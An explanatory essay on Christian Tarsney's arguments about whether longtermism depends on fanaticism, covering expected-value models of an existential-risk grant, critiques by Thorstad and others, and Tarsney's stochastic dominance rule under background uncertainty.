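# Christian Tarsney on whether longtermism depends on fanaticism

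## The question and the million-dollar test case

Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on the possible effects of our actions on the far future. The usual argument for it is that almost everyone who will ever live may not have been born yet. Civilization could last for hundreds of millions of years on Earth alone, and if it spread to other stars it could last longer and support vastly more people. An act that made these people's existence slightly more likely might therefore do more good than anything we could do for people alive today. But a single donation will almost certainly make no difference to whether civilization survives, so the argument seems to depend entirely on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number.

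Christian Tarsney, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who earlier worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, has asked how far longtermism depends on this kind of reasoning. Two of Tarsney's papers bear on the answer. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) models a choice between spending $1 million on public health and spending it on existential risk, the risk of an event that ends human-originating civilization or permanently destroys its potential. *Exceeding Expectations* (2020) proposes a rule for when an agent may turn down a long shot.

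### Long shots and fanaticism

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. If a project has an even chance of saving ten lives and otherwise saves nobody, its expected value is five lives, so someone who maximizes expected value prefers it to saving four lives for certain. Few people would object to that, but the rule sets no minimum probability. Halving the probability and doubling the payoff leaves the expected value unchanged, however many times this is repeated.

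In a 2013 calculation that Tarsney quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the rule to a very small probability. On one estimate, future civilization might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. If that estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, the expected number is still 10⁵⁰. An act that reduces existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10⁻²⁰, then has an expected value of 10³⁰ lives. (Bostrom gives the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is lower than these figures imply, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) By this reasoning, we should give up enormous benefits to people now living for the sake of an act that will, for all practical purposes, do nothing.

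David Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates of this sort are inflated. Bostrom also gives a more cautious estimate, which leaves out space settlement and software minds and starts from 10¹⁶ lives. Even on that estimate, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. Smaller numbers make the conclusion less dramatic, but the reasoning stays the same.

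Bostrom had already applied the same reasoning to a mugging in a 2009 article called "Pascal's Mugging". A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises, in return, to use magical powers to bring you some astronomical benefit. You think the promise is almost certainly false. But if you maximize expected value and give the promise any probability above zero, you must hand over the wallet once the stranger names a large enough benefit, unless your confidence falls as fast as the promises grow. Tarsney's intuition about such cases is moderate. He thinks taking the long shot need not be irrational, but it seems wrong to him that rationality should *require* it.

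Tarsney calls a choice Pascalian when minuscule probabilities of extreme outcomes decide which option has the higher expected value. Fanaticism is the general willingness, in such choices, to give up any sure good for a tiny enough probability of a large enough one. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) defines it precisely as the claim that for any probability *ε* above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that *V* with probability *ε*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain. Anyone who maximizes expected value and puts no ceiling on how valuable outcomes can be must accept this, since any *V* greater than *v*/*ε* will do. Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) adds the counterpart for losses, that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse. This version matters when the aim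 is to avert a catastrophe.

Rejecting fanaticism is difficult, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Suppose you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. That looks like a good trade. So does the next, for a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so does each one after it, since every swap multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers the probability by only a tenth of one per cent. After 50,000 swaps you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. If every trade was an improvement, and if "better than" is transitive (when A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), then the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call this conclusion recklessness,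 and it is fanaticism or close to it. To avoid it, one must either deny transitivity or say that at some point a tiny loss of probability outweighs any increase in the payoff. They call the latter position timidity, and find it implausible too.

Wilkinson goes further and argues that fanaticism is the least bad option. If we avoid it by giving additional lives less value as their number grows, the value of a gamble can depend on how many good lives the world already contains. A philanthropist might then need to know about lives in ancient Egypt before choosing between two charities. If we instead reject fanaticism but keep our rankings the same when all the payoffs grow in proportion, then somewhere between certainty and the tiny probability we want to ignore, there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that an astronomical payoff at the lower one is no better than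 a trivial payoff at the higher one. Wilkinson responds to the intuition that fanaticism is absurd by pointing out that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic loss.

This last point seems only to weaken the intuition. Someone who has learned to take a 1 per cent risk seriously may still balk at one of 10⁻³⁰, and fanaticism has problems that do not depend on intuitions about small numbers. Beckstead and Thomas show that it conflicts with some very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another, and that it leads to an obsession with infinite payoffs, in which any chance of one, however small, outranks any finite good. Tarsney has since taken a middle position. The summary of his short book *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) describes a view on which rationality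 permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and of its opposite.

### The epistemic challenge

Someone with no objection to long shots may still doubt longtermism because they think we cannot predict how our actions will affect the far future. Tarsney calls this the epistemic challenge. As we look further ahead, the stakes grow but our ability to predict our effects shrinks, perhaps faster than the stakes grow.

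This pessimism has considerable support. Experts on politics and economics often forecast little better than chance, and the few studies that compare shorter and longer horizons find that accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens. Nobody has a set of scored forecasts that reaches beyond a century. In complex systems, tiny differences in starting conditions can grow into large differences later. If societies behave this way in the respects that matter, no feasible measurement of the present would be precise enough to predict the distant future. There are also few historical examples of people who foresaw the results of their own actions even a few centuries ahead, though Tarsney allows that the founders of dynasties and family fortunes may be exceptions. G. E. Moore thought in 1903 that no rational person would base a choice on a forecast that went beyond a few centuries.

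The epistemic challenge and the worry about fanaticism are different objections, though they are easy to confuse because both hold that the far future is too speculative to act on. The epistemic challenge is about how large the expected value of working for the far future is. It may be small once we account for how our influence fades over time, and someone who always maximizes expected value can raise this objection. The worry about fanaticism is about what an expected value obliges us to do. Even if it is huge and correctly calculated, we may still be free to prefer a sure good.

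The natural reply to the epistemic challenge is that even a faint possibility of lasting influence can give a project a high expected value, but this reply leads straight to fanaticism. Suppose, for illustration, that a sceptic sees only one chance in a million that anything we do now will matter in ten thousand years. Suppose also that if effects do last, they last into a future of 10¹⁶ lives, and that some project would then have one chance in a million of securing that future. The expected value of the project is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or ten thousand lives. The sceptic may be almost entirely right about prediction and still lose the argument. But all of the project's advantage comes from an outcome with a probability of one in a trillion. Tarsney's own calculations end in a similar place, favouring longtermism in a way that "should make us slightly uneasy".

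### The grant

Whether the unease is justified depends on how small the probabilities are in a realistic case. Tarsney considers a philanthropic organization with a broad remit and $1 million to give away. It can fund public health programmes in the developing world or work on existential risk, such as research on pandemics from new pathogens.

Tarsney bases the value of the public health grant on the charity evaluator GiveWell's best figure in 2021, which was about $3,000 per life saved, for vitamin A supplements. At that price, $1 million saves about 333 lives. Tarsney counts each life saved as 30 quality-adjusted life years (years of life in full health), for a total of 10,000, and calls this amount of value one valon. Doing nothing with the money counts as zero. The existential risk grant therefore has the higher expected value if and only if it is worth more than one valon. Another use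 of the money, such as improving the lives of farmed animals, might well do more good in the near term than vitamin A supplements, but Tarsney finds that raising the benchmark ten or a hundred times would not change the main conclusions much.

In the model, the existential risk grant produces no value for the next thousand years. This assumption is harsh, since research on pandemics would presumably help with ordinary outbreaks too. The grant's value depends entirely on *p*, the amount by which it raises the probability that civilization survives those thousand years, and on what follows if it does.

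The grant's long-term effects are worth a great deal only if it makes a persistent difference, which means that it puts the world in a better state that lasts, when the worse state would also have lasted. A new constitution that protects some liberty may not make a persistent difference, because a later government could repeal it, or the same liberty might have arrived fifty years later anyway. A change can also last without doing any good. Tarsney remarks that anyone can bury a corrosion-resistant object deep underground and be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years. The survival of civilization looks better on every count, since it matters enormously and extinction is hard to reverse.

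Even so, the difference need not last for ever. The model includes nullifying events, after which it no longer matters whether the grant succeeded. A negative event would be a war that destroys civilization 20,000 years after the grant saves it, leaving the world just as it would have been had the grant failed. A positive event could occur if the grant fails and humanity dies out, but another intelligent species later evolves on Earth and builds a civilization, or one arrives from elsewhere in the universe. The loss then stops growing because another civilization has taken humanity's place. Tarsney calls these events "exogenous" because their probability does not depend on where the $1 million goes, so even a war that a civilization brings on itself can count.

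The yearly rate of nullifying events, *r*, combines both kinds and represents the epistemic challenge in the model. At a higher rate, the grant's effect is likely to disappear sooner, so the distant future adds less to its expected value. Tarsney keeps *r* constant, although many people expect existential risk to decline once humanity has come through a dangerous period. Elliott Thornley points out in a *Summary* of the paper that a constant *r* is compatible with this expectation, since it applies only after the first thousand years and the dangerous period may be over by then.

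Tarsney grants the longtermist several assumptions for the sake of argument. Tarsney assumes that agents can assign precise probabilities to everything that bears on their decision, and that they should maximize expected value. Tarsney also assumes that the value of an outcome is the total welfare it contains, with future people counting as much as present ones, and that the right act is the one with the best consequences by that measure. Many philosophers reject one or more of these assumptions, but their objections are separate from the epistemic challenge, which Tarsney wants to examine alone. Tarsney had already questioned maximizing expected value in *Exceeding Expectations*, the earlier of the two papers.

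On matters of fact, Tarsney does the opposite, leaning towards figures unfavourable to longtermism where the evidence leaves room. He uses GiveWell's best estimate for the public health grant and assumes that its last dollar does as much good as its first. He also assumes that civilization on Earth will produce no more welfare per year in the far future than it does today and that nobody will ever travel faster than light, and he deliberately underestimates *p*. If the existential risk grant comes out ahead under these assumptions, it should also do so under more generous ones, but if it doesn't, a longtermist can still reply that the figures were too pessimistic.

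This is a sensible way to test the epistemic challenge, but it makes the problem of fanaticism look worse than it may be. The lower we set *p*, the smaller the probability on which any advantage of the existential risk grant depends. Tarsney's lower bound for *p* is two in a hundred trillion, but Tarsney considers one in ten million optimistic but reasonable. Someone who accepts the higher figure is still relying on a small probability, though it is five million times larger.

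## The grant judged by expected value

Whether the existential risk grant is worth more than one valon depends heavily on whether humanity ever settles other stars, so Tarsney builds two models. In the cubic growth model, settlers start spreading out from Earth a thousand years from now. In the steady state model, humanity never leaves the Solar System.

### If humanity settles the stars

If settlers move outward in every direction at a constant speed, the region they occupy is a sphere, and its volume grows with the cube of time. Tarsney assumes that a civilization's value rises with the number of stars it has reached, because stars provide the energy and materials that support a population. The grant's expected value in valons is then

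p × ∫₀ᵀ [vₑ + vₛ n(st)] e⁻ʳᵗ dt

Here t is the number of years since the thousand-year mark, and T is the time when the last stars burn out, about 10¹⁴ years on. The square bracket gives the value a civilization adds in year t. Part of it, vₑ, comes from Earth. The rest is vₛ, the yearly value of one settled star, times n(st), the number of stars within the distance settlers have covered by then at speed s. The factor e⁻ʳᵗ is the probability that no nullifying event has yet occurred, and it shrinks the value of later years as a discount rate would. The grant makes survival only slightly more likely, so p scales the value of survival down to the value of the grant.

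To estimate p, Tarsney starts with what all of humanity could achieve. He thinks that if everyone worked for a thousand years only on making sure humanity survived that period, they could surely raise the probability of survival by at least one percentage point. Five billion people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year supply 10¹³ hours a year, or 10¹⁶ in a thousand years. A million dollars hires ten people for a year, which is 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total. If every hour helps equally, the grant raises the probability by two trillionths of one percentage point, so p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

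This is almost certainly too low, because the first hours spent on a neglected problem usually achieve more than later ones, and work done today can help avert disasters in all ten centuries. Estimates for actual programmes are higher. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would remove at least 1% of the risk that biotechnology causes human extinction this century. They put that risk between 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻², which implies a p between 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

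Tarsney supposes that the average star supports 300 million people with lives about as good as happy lives today, or 30,000 valons per star per year, against 600,000 for Earth. He also assumes that settlement spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. This is one of his less cautious inputs, but at the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, about 0.00006 of light speed, the model would hardly differ from one without settlement.

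The effect of r is easiest to see while the settlers are still inside the Milky Way, which takes them about 1.3 million years to fill. With d stars per cubic light year (about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵), the settlers have reached (4/3)πds³t³ stars by year t. The integral of t³e⁻ʳᵗ over all future time is 6/r⁴, so the grant is worth roughly 8πpvₛds³/r⁴, or 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶/r⁴ valons, leaving out Earth's small contribution. If nullifying events come once every 10,000 years on average, r is 10⁻⁴ and the grant is worth 3.3 valons, more than the public health grant. If they come once every 1,000 years, it is worth ten thousand times less. The two grants break even at an r of about 1.35 × 10⁻⁴, or one event every 7,400 years.

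| Yearly rate of nullifying events (r) | Grant's value with settlement (valons) | Grant's value without settlement (valons) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 33,200 | 0.0012 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.7 × 10⁷ | 0.012 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 |

(For the last rate with settlement, the running text of Tarsney's paper has 4.39 × 10¹², but the equation yields the figure in his table, which appears here.)

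Tarsney does not try to estimate r, because we know so little about what goes into it. The most pessimistic academic estimate he found is Martin Rees's, which gives humanity even odds of surviving the century. That implies a risk of about 0.7 per cent a year, so Tarsney treats 10⁻² as a safe upper bound. He doubts that new civilizations would replace humanity, if it vanished, at a rate above 10⁻⁶ a year. But plausible estimates of how often intelligent life arises elsewhere span more than 200 orders of magnitude, and he sees no clear reason to rule out an r of 10⁻²⁰ or less.

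### If humanity stays near Earth

Without settlement, the star term drops out and the formula becomes pvₑ∫₀ᵀe⁻ʳᵗdt. The end point T falls to 500 million years, the earliest date at which a brightening Sun might make Earth uninhabitable. The grant would be worth only 6 valons even if nothing ever nullified its effect. To break even, it needs an r of no more than about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, or one nullifying event every 83 million years, which is a very demanding condition. Tarsney thinks the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth could exceed that rate by itself.

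This result depends heavily on the pessimistic inputs, however. If p is 10⁻¹⁰ and the Solar System eventually produces a hundred times as much value per year as Earth does now, the threshold rises to 0.006 events a year, or about one every 170 years. Even a civilization on a single planet could plausibly meet that threshold. Settling the stars makes the case for longtermism much easier to make, but isn't strictly necessary.

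### Allowing for uncertainty

These results use a single value for each input, as if we knew it. Since we don't, an expected value must average over the possibilities, and the average can differ greatly from the result for the most likely case. Suppose humanity will settle the stars, and you are 99 per cent sure that r is 10⁻³ but think there is a 1 per cent chance that it is 10⁻⁵. The first possibility contributes almost nothing to the expected value, while the second contributes 1 per cent of 33,200 valons. The grant's expected value is therefore about 332 valons, although you are nearly certain that its actual value is less than one.

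Tarsney avoids full probability distributions because their extreme ends, which are largely guesswork, would decide the answer. He instead uses the lowest credence, or degree of belief, that we could reasonably give to a few favourable possibilities. For settlement, this minimum is one in a thousand. Assuming settlement happens, he gives one chance in a thousand to an r of 10⁻⁶ or less and one in a hundred to a speed of at least 0.8 of light speed. He also gives one chance in a million to the Dyson Spheres scenario, in which structures around each star capture its energy to run enormous numbers of happy simulated minds. Each star then yields 10²⁰ valons a year. He keeps the other inputs, including p, at their pessimistic values.

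| Favourable possibilities | Minimum joint credence | Grant's minimum value (valons) |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement only | 10⁻³ | 0.000012 |
| Settlement and high speed | 10⁻⁵ | 0.000014 |
| Settlement and low r | 10⁻⁶ | 47 |
| Settlement and Dyson spheres | 10⁻⁹ | 1,110 |
| Settlement, low r and Dyson spheres | 10⁻¹² | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |
| All four | 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |

Settlement and a low r are enough to put the existential risk grant ahead. On the same inputs, the public health grant would come out ahead only if the joint probability of those two were below one in 47 million. If we count all four possibilities, the existential risk grant is worth 160 billion times as much as the public health grant, but their joint probability is 10⁻¹⁴ before we include p. The chance that this $1 million secures such a future is 2 × 10⁻²⁸.

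Tarsney points out that the same reasoning could extend to ethics. If we also maximize expected value when we are unsure which moral theory is true, a very small credence in total utilitarianism might be enough to determine what we should do, because that theory assigns so much value to the far future. Many philosophers reject this way of handling moral uncertainty.

### Doubts about the inputs

One of the journal's referees told Tarsney that they might give Dyson spheres and near-light speeds a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The payoffs in the model are far too small to make up for odds that low. Tarsney considers such confidence excessive, because both possibilities seem technologically feasible and future people would have reason to gather resources whatever their goals were. But he grants that the judgement is partly subjective and invites readers to repeat the calculation with their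 own credences. With the referee's credences, the existential risk grant still has the higher expected value, because the 47 valons in the table don't depend on either possibility.

They do depend on the ordinary speed of settlement, which Thorstad thinks is far too high in Tarsney's model (*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, 2023). Tarsney's settlers move on from each new planet at once. Thorstad supposes that a colony takes a thousand years to become so crowded that people want to leave, and that the next star is about five light years away. Settlement then advances at 0.005 of light speed, a twentieth of the speed in Tarsney's model, and the break-even r falls from 0.000135 to 0.0000145. Settlers reach 8,000 times fewer stars by any given date, but the threshold falls only about tenfold because the grant's value depends on the fourth power of r.

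The change matters more under the minimum credences, where Thorstad's speed reduces the 47 valons to about 0.04. Dyson spheres combined with a low r would still yield over 10⁸ valons, but not for someone who shares the referee's credences. A person who accepts both criticisms can therefore maximize expected value and still prefer the public health grant, if p is as low as 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If p is 25 times higher, which is well within the range Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures imply, the existential risk grant again has the higher expected value.

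Thorstad also doubts that there will be many people in the future. In one projection he cites, fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. A population that shrank this quickly would almost disappear within the thousand years that Tarsney's model leaves out, so there would be little far future to protect. But Thorstad accepts that such projections could be wrong, and a modest chance of a large future population preserves most of the expected value.

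Thorstad's other main criticism, in *High risk, low reward*, concerns risk over time. Many people who urge us to reduce existential risk also believe that it is very high, perhaps 20 per cent this century. If it stayed at that level, r would be about 0.0022, and with Tarsney's other inputs the grant would be worth some 0.00002 valons even with settlement, because preventing one catastrophe does little good if another soon follows. Thorstad argues that anyone who thinks both that risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value needs to believe in a "time of perils", a phrase that goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level.

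The value of reducing risk this century depends greatly on how long the dangerous period lasts. In Thorstad's model, risk is 20 per cent a century during the period and 0.01 per cent a century afterwards. If the period lasts two centuries, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth as much as 160 centuries of human life at its present value. If it lasts fifty centuries, the same reduction is worth a tenth of one century.

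Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting humanity to become safe are too weak. Humanity may become wiser, but nobody has explained how this would make existential risk hundreds of times smaller. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but in the economic model behind this hope, the danger comes from consumption, whereas the people most worried about existential risk mainly blame new technology. Colonies on other planets would protect us from asteroids but, at least in the near term, probably not from engineered diseases or a hostile AI. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the period of danger.

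Tarsney has similar doubts. He observes that a century ago people could hardly have imagined most of today's gravest risks, and that later technology may create new ones. But his argument requires only some credence that r will be low. Uncertainty about r also has much the same effect as a falling rate, because the longer a civilization lasts without a nullifying event, the more likely it is that such events were rare all along. Thorstad's criticism is therefore a serious problem for anyone who is confident that the future will be safe, but a much smaller one for someone who gives a safe future one chance in a thousand.

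A constant risk could also be lower than Thorstad's pessimists suppose. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Nicholas Stern's well-known figure of 0.1 per cent a year is at least ten times too high. In Tarsney's model with settlement, that change alone raises the grant's value from 0.00034 to 3.3 valons and reverses the ranking.

Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *The Meta-Epistemic Objection to Longtermism* (2024), arguing that our expectations about the future a billion years from now should not influence us at all, because any action has so many possible good and bad consequences that we could never be justified in expecting it to do appreciable good so far ahead. It is also hard to count on surviving that long. A calculation in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* shows that even a risk of 0.001 per cent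 per thousand years leaves less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting a billion years.

Tarsney's argument does not depend on looking a billion years ahead, however. With settlement and an r of 10⁻⁵, the grant is worth 33,200 valons, and 99 per cent of that value arrives within about a million years. Schwitzgebel could reply that a million years is also too far ahead. He would then have to argue that p is smaller than 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and Tarsney allows that someone might argue this from the chaos in human affairs.

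Tarsney finds these doubts about p less compelling than the worry that a civilization might survive for millions of years but drift between good and bad institutions or values, so that saving it has an expected value close to zero. Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, similarly complains that arguments for reducing existential risk usually ignore the suffering that the far future may contain. Tarsney replies that it would be a strange coincidence if the good and the bad cancelled almost exactly. To reduce 160 billion valons to one, they would have to match to better than one part in a hundred billion. This is a good reply to the claim that survival has no expected value, but it does not show that the value is positive. If the bad outweighs the good, the same large numbers make the grant enormously harmful. The model gives no reason to rule this out, because Tarsney assumes from the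 start that Earth and each settled star have positive value.

### How Pascalian the choice is

Even if the existential risk grant has the higher expected value, its lead may depend on extreme outcomes. To measure how much, Tarsney lists each option's possible payoffs from worst to best and removes the same small amount of probability from each end. He then recalculates the expected values to find the smallest cut, μ*, that changes which option ranks first. The choice scores 1 − 2μ*, so a score very close to 1 means that very improbable outcomes decide it. Tarsney offers this only as a rough guide, since two nearly equal options also score close to 1 even when nothing extreme is at stake.

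Tarsney argues that if p is near its lower bound and most of the grant's value depends on several unlikely assumptions about the future, ignoring a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less could be enough to put public health first. But he thinks someone might reasonably believe that p is around 10⁻⁷ and that settlement, high speeds, very productive stars and a very low r are each more likely than not. We might then have to ignore a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more, which is at least ten billion times larger.

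*Extinction risk and longtermism* goes further and denies that longtermists need tiny probabilities at all. It quotes Nick Beckstead's view that we should not be very confident that humanity will survive for a billion years, or that it won't. Beckstead may be right, but a long future can be fairly likely even if the chance that $1 million brings it about is tiny. If a payoff is the difference the grant makes, as Tarsney's figures assume, a cut of size p removes every case in which the grant saves civilization.

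The choice looks less Pascalian if we count the value of the whole world as the payoff. Suppose civilization has an even chance of surviving and the grant raises that chance by p. Both options then offer a long future at roughly even odds. Ignoring a tiny probability of the best and worst outcomes barely changes the grant's advantage, unless that advantage comes from something as improbable as Dyson spheres.

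Tarsney thinks the case for longtermism survives the epistemic challenge if we simply maximize expected value. But on some plausible views of the world, though not all, the existential risk grant's lead depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Longtermism may therefore require us either to tolerate fanaticism or to accept what he calls "plausible but non-obvious empirical claims". He does not say how small a probability must be before we should stop trusting expected value, so someone who accepts the more favourable reading still has to decide whether one chance in a hundred million is too small to act on.

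## The grant judged by stochastic dominance

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney proposes a way to answer that question without choosing a cut-off for small probabilities in advance. He starts from a principle almost nobody disputes and argues that it requires much more than it seems to, because we are so uncertain about how much value the rest of the world contains.

### An accepted rule and a radical one

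One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Tarsney illustrates this with two tickets for the toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails. The Heads ticket pays more if the coin lands heads, but the Tails ticket still dominates because both give an even chance of at least $1 and only the Tails ticket gives a chance of $2.

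Almost all decision theorists accept that choosing a dominated option is irrational. If you moved the Tails ticket's prize from tails to heads, its odds would stay the same, and it would then do at least as well as the Heads ticket however the coin landed. Whatever amount you hope to win, the Tails ticket also gives you at least as good a chance of winning at least that much, so it is hard to see why you would take the Heads ticket.

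Tarsney's own proposal is far more controversial. He suggests that an option is rationally permissible whenever no alternative stochastically dominates it. He knows of only one earlier defender of this view, Charles Manski. Taken alone, the proposal seems to permit almost anything. Suppose you care only about saving lives and can save 1,000 people for certain. You would be free to take a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,001 instead, because the certain option gives you no chance of saving that many.

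### How background uncertainty creates dominance

The proposal becomes much stricter once we count the value that the world contains apart from the present choice. Tarsney calls our uncertainty about this value "background uncertainty". He assumes that an outcome's total value is the background value plus whatever the choice adds, and that these two amounts are statistically independent.

Suppose a gamble has even odds of saving two lives or causing one death, and the alternative is to do nothing. Considered by themselves, neither option dominates the other, because only the gamble can save two people and only doing nothing guarantees that nobody dies. This can change if you are unsure of the background value, which is the value the world contains apart from your choice, measured in lives. For any total x, the gamble raises the total to at least x if it succeeds and the background value was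 up to two lives short of x. It lowers the total below x if it fails and the background value was x or less than one life above it. The first range is twice as wide as the second, so the gamble makes a total of at least x more likely unless the background value is much more likely to fall just above x than just below it. If the gamble makes a total of at least x more likely for every x, it dominates doing nothing.

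Tarsney's Sufficiency Theorem generalizes this reasoning. Let Δ(v) be the first option's probability of yielding at least v, minus the second option's. The first option's upside is the area between Δ and zero where Δ is positive, and its downside is the area where Δ is negative. The first option dominates the second if its upside divided by its downside is greater than the largest factor by which the background's probability density changes across the range of possible payoffs.

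In the example, the upside is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the downside is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the ratio is 2, and the payoffs range over three lives. Suppose the background follows a Laplace distribution, which peaks in the middle and falls away exponentially on both sides, more slowly the larger its scale, ρ. Over three lives, its density changes by a factor of at most e^(3/ρ). This is less than 2 if ρ is greater than 3/ln 2, or about 4.3 lives, so anyone at least that uncertain about the value of the world must take the gamble. (The theorem is cautious here. Working out this gamble directly shows that a scale of 2.1 lives is enough.)

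Any option with a higher expected value will dominate if the background is uncertain enough and its tails are at least as heavy as those of a Laplace distribution. But some gambles need much more uncertainty than others. Tarsney imagines an agent who is 95 per cent sure that the background value lies within 500 lives of zero. The agent can take a gamble that has an even chance of costing one life and a smaller chance of saving two. The gamble has a higher expected value than doing nothing if the chance of saving two lives is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing if that chance is above 0.2523. These thresholds are almost the same, but if the prize is 2,000 lives, they are 0.00025 and 0.0030, so dominance requires the agent to gamble only when the chance of success is twelve times the expected-value threshold.

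### The threshold for long shots

The Necessity Theorem explains the difference. One option can dominate another only if the maximum of Δ(v) exceeds the maximum over x of ∫Δ⁻(x − y)β(y)dy. Here β is the background's probability density, and Δ⁻ is the size of Δ where Δ is negative and zero elsewhere. In other words, the option's largest advantage in the chance of reaching any given payoff, ignoring the background, must exceed the largest reduction its downside causes in the chance of reaching any given overall total.

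Suppose that the public health grant yields one valon for certain, while the existential risk grant yields an enormous payoff with probability q and otherwise nothing. However large the payoff, the existential risk grant cannot raise the chance of reaching any level by more than q. Choosing it also means giving up the sure valon, which matters for reaching a total of x if the background value falls within one valon below x. For the existential risk grant to dominate, q must therefore exceed roughly the chance that the background falls in its likeliest one-valon interval. For a Laplace background that chance is about 1/(2ρ), with ρ in valons, so ρ must exceed about 1/(2q).

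This calculation from the theorem gives only a necessary condition. We can derive a sharper one from Tarsney's footnote on Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite good. He finds that, with a Laplace background of scale 1,000, the agent must give up slightly more than 10 units of value for a 1 per cent chance of an infinite payoff. A finite payoff that is vast compared with the background has almost the same effect. The formula behind this example implies that the existential risk grant dominates once ρ reaches about 1/q, twice the minimum that the Necessity Theorem sets.

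The next table applies both conditions to the grant. If survival would almost certainly lead to an enormous future, q equals p. If the grant's lead also depends on something else, such as settlement, q is p multiplied by the probability of that. The last column gives the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the distribution) at which the grant dominates, counting a valon as 333 lives.

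| What the grant's lead depends on | q | ρ must exceed (valons) | Grant dominates at about (valons) | Interquartile range (lives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, with p = 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁶ | 10⁷ | 5 × 10⁹ |
| Survival, with p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| The lower p, settlement and low r | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²² |
| The lower p, settlement, low r and Dyson spheres | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁸ |

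Tarsney's simpler rule of thumb is that q must exceed the sure good divided by the interquartile range. For a Laplace background, this falls between the two conditions in the table. If you could save 10 lives for certain and your interquartile range were 10⁹ lives, the threshold would be about 10⁻⁸. If you could either save 100 lives for certain or cut the risk of existential catastrophe by one in a billion, you would need an interquartile range well above 10¹¹ lives before the second option was likely to dominate. He thinks our uncertainty is plausibly that great. A cut of 10⁻³⁰ would require a vastly larger interquartile range, even though its expected value might still be 10²² lives.

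The dominance rule differs from ignoring every probability below some fixed level. Suppose a thousand times as much money would save a thousand times as many lives and reduce existential risk a thousand times as much. Under a fixed cut-off, we might ignore a small donation to existential risk work but take a large one seriously. Under the dominance rule, both would need the same amount of background uncertainty. The rule also offers some protection against Pascal's mugger. Once your confidence in the mugger's promise falls below a level set by the value of your wallet and your background uncertainty, you are not required to pay, however large the promise, though you still may.

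### How uncertain we are

Tarsney argues that the interquartile range of our background uncertainty must be at least on the order of 10⁹ lives, and may be far greater. About 10¹¹ humans, more than 10¹⁸ mammals and more than 10²¹ vertebrates have ever lived, and we can say very little about whether all these lives were good on average. We know even less about life on other planets. According to one estimate he cites, the universe is at least 7.7 times larger than the part we can observe, and he knows of no cosmologist who has proposed an upper limit.

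The tails matter too, because the theorems would have little force if very large and very small totals were too improbable. Cosmologists have suggested a prior distribution for the volume V of a finite universe under which the probability density falls as V^(−5/3), much more slowly than an exponential. If you are unsure which distribution is right, your overall distribution has tails as heavy as those of the heaviest-tailed one to which you give any credence. Tarsney adds that thin tails would require strange confidence, because you would have to consider one enormous total vastly more probable than another that differed from it by a single unit, with no evidence to tell them apart.

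If the interquartile range were only 10⁹ lives, the existential risk grant would not dominate even with p at 10⁻⁷. The range would have to be about five times as wide, and our uncertainty about the welfare of past humans could easily be that large. With p at its lower bound, the grant would need a range of 2 × 10¹⁶ lives, which probably means counting animals or life elsewhere. If the grant's lead also depends on settlement and a low r, the required range rises to about twenty times the lower bound for the number of vertebrates that have ever lived, which is 10²¹. In a footnote to *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney concludes that the dominance rule probably requires existential risk work when that work maximizes expected value, but he regards the case as borderline.

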